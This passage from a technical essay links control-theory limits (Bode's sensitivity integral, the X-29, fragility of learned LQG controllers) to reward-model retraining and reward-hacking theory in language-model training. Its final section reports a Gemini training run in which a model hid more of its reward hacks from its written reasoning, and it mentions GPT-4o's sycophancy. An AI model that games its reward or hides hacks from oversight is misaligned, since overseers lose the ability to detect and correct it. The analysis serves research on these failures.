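| Slow adaptation | Small policy steps between updates | One test, which favored larger steps |
| Persistent excitation | Fresh labels on varied responses | Fresh labels helped; variety suggested only |
| Leakage | Keeping old comparisons | Tested, with the best results |
| Projection | Limits on how far the reward model may change | Suggested only |
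| Dead zone | No update when errors are within label noise | Suggested only |

Surprisingly, the longest interval gave the best result when Ackermann and colleagues compared retraining every 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training samples (first row). They suspect this is because each retraining also resets the value function, a network that predicts the reward and steadies the policy's updates, and a reset network is inaccurate at first. Their test also used no new labels, so frequent retraining added little information. The case for small steps therefore rests on the length example and on control, and a proper test would vary the step size with fresh labels.

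In the third row, old comparisons anchor the reward model, and the KL penalty anchors the policy. Wolf and colleagues got their most robust results by returning the policy to the reference every round, whereas Ackermann and colleagues gained most from letting the policy's anchor move. The two findings are compatible if a moving anchor is safe only while the latest policy is still good. In that case, a developer could return to the last policy that people had approved instead of the reference policy, although neither experiment tried this.

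Old comparisons anchor the reward model better than leakage, which pulls a parameter toward a value chosen for safety, because they contain real judgments about responses that the policy may produce again.

### Correcting faster than the policy exploits

Because developers release the policy and not the reward model, the reward model can be badly wrong about almost every possible response, as long as it is right about the ones the policy may move to before the next correction. This requirement is far weaker than robustness to unlimited optimization, and the results over four rounds suggest that even small reward models can come close to meeting it. There is therefore good reason to doubt that the curves for fixed reward models predict how a well-run training program will turn out.

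The argument requires human labels to arrive before the policy has changed much, and tasks that need longer training will need more labels. The responses also have to differ enough to be informative. If all of a policy's answers are equally long, comparing them provides no information about how length affects preferences, just as a constant command left one of Rohrs's two gains undetermined.

Above all, the labels for the new responses must be correct. Suppose annotators in the length example always give longer answers a credit of 0.5 and never notice when an answer is too long. Every retrained reward model then still has e = 0.5, and after 12 units of optimization the policy is 6 points worse than the reference policy, however many times the developer retrains. The length drifts as k did under a constant sensor offset, because the correction relies on the faulty measurement. Wolf and colleagues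 and Ackermann and colleagues could not observe this failure, since they used the same gold model to label the data and to judge the results. OpenAI's ratings from ChatGPT users were fresh human labels, but they may have helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic.

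## Limits that no design removes

The fragility in Doyle's example comes from the LQG design method, because other controllers for the same plant tolerate far larger errors. A better method removes the fragility but loses some performance. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* that such a loss is unavoidable for linear filters. Other fragility comes from the plant, and every controller for that plant shares it. Preference learning has this second kind of problem too. For example, if annotators never notice that an answer is too long, no retraining schedule can supply the missing information.

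### Bode's integral

The sensitivity function of a feedback loop is

S(jω) = 1/(1 + L(jω))

where L(jω) is the loop's response from the Nyquist plot. Feedback multiplies an error at frequency ω by |S(jω)|, so it helps where |S| is below 1 and does harm where |S| is above 1. Because |S| is also the reciprocal of the distance from the Nyquist curve to −1, a high peak in |S| means a poor margin.

The engineer Hendrik Bode found that the logarithm of |S|, added up over all frequencies, is fixed:

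∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pₖ)

The pₖ are the loop's unstable poles, and their real parts are the rates at which deviations grow without feedback. If the loop has none, the integral is zero, so reducing error at some frequencies increases it at others. Halving the error over a band 1 radian per second wide requires doubling it over another band of the same width, or raising it by 7% over a band ten times as wide. With unstable poles, the integral is positive, so the increases outweigh the reductions.

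The formula assumes that the closed loop is stable and that the loop gain L(jω) falls faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. It doesn't apply to the modeled LQR loop, whose gain falls only in proportion to 1/ω, so LQR can keep |S| ≤ 1 at every frequency without contradicting it.

The integral also separates the two kinds of fragility in Doyle's example. The plant has two unstable poles at 1, so the integral is 2π for any stable controller that stabilizes the plant, including the LQG controller. With q = σ = 1, the LQG design has |S| = 18.9 at zero frequency. If the hardware allowed loop shaping up to 20 radians per second, spreading the same total evenly over that range would give |S| = exp(2π/20), or 1.37, so most of the LQG design's fragility would be avoidable. If the hardware reached only 3 radians per second, |S| would have to peak at 8.1 or more under any design method.

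### The X-29

Gunter Stein, who developed loop transfer recovery with Doyle, centered a 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, on Bode's integral. In the published version, Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. A model matches the hardware only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Nearly all the dirt has to fit below that frequency, although in theory the engineer could spread it in an extremely thin layer over an unlimited range.

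Stein's main example is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds for efficiency, which left it severely unstable at lower speeds. Its unstable pole reached 6 radians per second, so a small pitching motion would double about every 0.12 seconds. Stein puts the available bandwidth Ωₐ at 40 radians per second, and the design was meant to perform well up to Ω₁ = 3 radians per second.

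Suppose |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, stays at a constant peak M up to Ωₐ, and is 1 above that. Bode's integral then becomes

Ωₐ ln M − Ω₁ = πp, so M = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ)

For the X-29, M is about 1.7, which guarantees a phase margin of 34 degrees. Stein's realizable version of this loop reached 35, but the military specification required 45. By the same formula, guaranteeing 45 degrees would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, twice what the aircraft had.

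Several teams worked on the X-29's controller with modern optimization tools, and according to Stein those tools hid the problem until late in the project. No team found a controller that met the specification, and the X-29 flew only because it received an exemption.

Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked the case with detailed models of the aircraft. The integral held to every decimal place shown. The available bandwidth of 40 radians per second was also reasonable, but Stein had attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate. Grauer attributes it mainly to the actuators and to a part of the control law that compensates for their lag. Without that compensation, the available bandwidth would have been about 25 radians per second. An engineer can therefore extend the available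 bandwidth somewhat by design. Grauer concludes that Stein's calculation gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set a design's limits.

### How much data a fragile plant requires

Bode's integral applies even when the engineer knows the plant perfectly. If the controller has to be learned from data, there is a further limit. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, consider a linear plant with an unknown parameter θ. An exploration policy operates the plant N times and records the inputs and measurements. An algorithm then turns the recordings into a controller, whose excess cost is its LQG cost minus that of the best controller for the true plant. For any such algorithm,

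worst expected excess cost ≥ Tr(HF⁻¹)/(4N)

H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the cost rises when an engineer designs the controller for a slightly wrong θ. F, the Fisher information, measures how precisely one recording determines θ. With a single parameter, Tr(HF⁻¹) is H/F. The bound has this form because N recordings can't generally estimate θ with a variance much below 1/(NF), and an error e in θ raises the cost by about He²/2.

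The worst case is over plants close to the one of interest, because an algorithm judged on a single plant could ignore the data and always return the right controller for that plant. The theorem covers linear controllers whose loops stay some minimum distance from instability, and it requires recordings that are informative about θ and a large enough N. With less data, a fixed robust controller can do better than a learned one.

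For large N, certainty equivalence, which treats the estimate as the truth, has an expected excess cost of Tr(HF⁻¹)/(2N), within a factor of two of the bound. So certainty equivalence is not the problem when data are plentiful and the model has the right form. The same bound applies to methods that don't build a model, such as reinforcement learning on a history of measurements.

Lee and colleagues apply the bound to a digital version of Doyle's plant in which the strength of the control input is unknown. The penalty on control effort and the variance of the sensor noise both equal σ. As σ approaches zero, the optimal cost and the information in each recording both approach constants, but H grows as 2048/σ^1.5. Reducing σ by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies the data requirement by 1,000. A more accurate sensor makes the controller harder to learn because the optimal design becomes more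 aggressive. This leaves both the control loop and the filter close to instability, and an error in the estimated input strength couples them. When sensors measure the full state, H grows only as 1/√σ, so the same reduction in σ multiplies it by 10.

Lee and colleagues also give an example of a plant that is stable on its own, which Doyle's note left out. H grows at the same rate in this example. The table compares the original example with two others.

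| What changes | Optimal cost | Lower bound on excess cost grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Control effort and sensor noise σ shrink | Approaches a constant | 1/(Nσ^1.5) |
| A zero comes within ξ of the plant's poles | Grows at most as 1/ξ³ | 1/(Nξ⁴) |
| The sensor's weight s on the second state grows | Approaches 28 | s³/N |

In the first row, the LQG objective causes the difficulty. Fictitious noise or an H-infinity design would make the controller less sensitive to θ, but the controller would fall short of the LQG optimum even with unlimited data. The plant in the second row is hard for any controller because its zero almost hides the motion the controller has to correct. In the third row, the cost becomes more sensitive to θ while the recordings become less informative about it. Injecting strong random inputs during exploration increased this information roughly 950-fold, but it still fell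 toward zero as s grew.

More data doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. In a variant of the first example, the learner assumes a value for one entry of the input matrix that is off by ε, and treats it as known. The excess cost is then about proportional to ε²H however many recordings there are, and H has no upper limit.

### Balancing a pole by camera

*How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested whether limits from linear theory also affect controllers that learn from images. A simulated cart had to balance a one-meter pole. A neural network estimated the position of one point on the pole from camera images, and the controller received only those estimates. The researchers made the task harder by hiding the top of the pole, so the network had to track a lower point, whose position depends less on the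 pole's tilt.

Tracking a lower point gives the plant an unstable zero q, which moves toward the unstable pole p as more of the pole disappears. For any controller, the largest amplification of sensor noise is then at least

|pq − 1| / |p − q|

The second column of the table gives the result of this formula for the simulated cart. The other columns show the average number of time steps, out of 500, before the pole tilted too far or the cart left its track.

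| Visible part of pole | Minimum peak amplification | Reinforcement learning, exact position | Reinforcement learning, depth camera | Reinforcement learning, color camera | H-infinity, exact position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 500 | 500 | 420 | 380 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 500 | 500 | 252 | 296 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 500 | 471 | 125 | 127 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 89 | 93 | 81 | 14 |

The network's typical error was only 0.03% of the position's range with the depth camera and 0.25% with the color camera. Yet with the color camera, hiding a tenth of the pole reduced the share of fully successful trials from 58% to 1%. A poor view combined with a noisy sensor reduced success far more than a poor view alone, as expected from the formula.

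The formula doesn't explain every result in the table. With 70% of the pole visible, reinforcement learning failed even when it received exact positions and so had no sensor noise to amplify. Training may not have found a working controller within its 10,000 episodes. Xu and colleagues suspect that in very difficult tasks only a nearly optimal policy earns enough reward to learn from. The H-infinity controllers, which used a linear model fitted to data, did worse for another reason. They balanced the pole well from small starting angles but failed almost at once from larger ones.

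### Proxies that can never be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known impossibility result for proxy rewards. In the paper's terms, two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. An unhackable proxy would be safe to optimize, since no increase in proxy reward could lower true reward.

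Unhackable proxy rewards hardly exist. If the policy may be any probability distribution over actions, such a proxy must either be constant or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does (unless the true reward is constant). The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

For single responses, the reason is simple. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the responses' rewards, and the weights are the policy's probabilities. Unless the proxy is just a rescaled and shifted copy of the true reward, some change to the probabilities raises the proxy sum and lowers the true one. Ranking every response correctly is not enough:

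| Response | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

This proxy would get every comparison right. But a policy that gives A and C equally often averages 1.5 on both scales, while one that always gives B has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1.

The same result holds when only good policies are considered. Skalse and colleagues prove it for all policies within a fixed distance of the best achievable reward, and for policies that are nearly deterministic. It holds for any set in which a policy can change slightly in every direction without leaving the set, such as the policies within a given KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability.

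With a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. In one example, a robot decides which of three equally valuable rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

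Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and recommend validating any policy trained on them before deployment. That advice is sound, but their theorem is a weak reason to expect failure, because it shows only that a harmful change exists. It doesn't show that training will find that change or that the loss will be large. They also call their definition "arguably too strict".

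Error tolerance requires only that the optimized policy beat the reference policy, and imperfect proxies can meet this standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the corrected proxies its method produces do.

### Low error and high regret

A policy's regret is the amount by which its true reward falls short of the best possible. Fluri and colleagues (2024) showed that a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a policy with high regret. Suppose 0.1% of the responses in the data are flawed and have a true reward of 0, while the rest have a true reward of 1. A reward model that gives each flawed response a 2 and scores the rest correctly has an average error of only 0.002. The policy that maximizes the model's score gives only flawed responses, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

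Low error guarantees low regret if the data cover every response well enough. If each response has a probability of at least d in the data and the average error is ε, no score can be off by more than ε/d. The regret of the policy with the highest proxy reward is then at most 2ε/d. How small the error must be depends on the dataset, and no error above zero is small enough to give this guarantee for every dataset with full coverage. With a million equally likely responses, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.00000005. A language model can produce far more than a million responses, so the guarantee has no practical use without some limit on how far the policy may move.

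More data of the same kind may not fix this. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained directly on the fitted reward can fail even though the fitted reward approaches the true one as comparisons accumulate. A pessimistic version of the training succeeds if the data meet a coverage condition.

Aouad and colleagues' √(log M) limit on the gain from M comparisons is the closest counterpart to Lee and colleagues' lower bound. Both hold however the data are used, but the √(log M) limit applies to the improvement over the reference policy, not the distance from the best possible policy.

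### Hidden shortcuts in a Gemini training run

A result from a Google training run looks like Bode's trade-off. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

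The penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks, because in a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. But each condition was run only once, and the penalized run was small and not part of any production model's training.

There is no sign in these figures of a conserved total. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run. If the number of hacks grew by the same percentage, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have increased by 35 while open ones decreased by only 9. In a control loop, by contrast, the unstable poles determine the total, and redesigning a stable controller cannot change it.

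No comparable law is known for reward hacking, and there is reason to doubt that a general one exists. Bode's integral holds even when the engineer's model is perfect, but if the proxy were identical to the true reward, hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it would be impossible. Correcting a reward model's error on one kind of response does not necessarily create an error on another, though a developer who checks only the corrected kind would not notice if it did.
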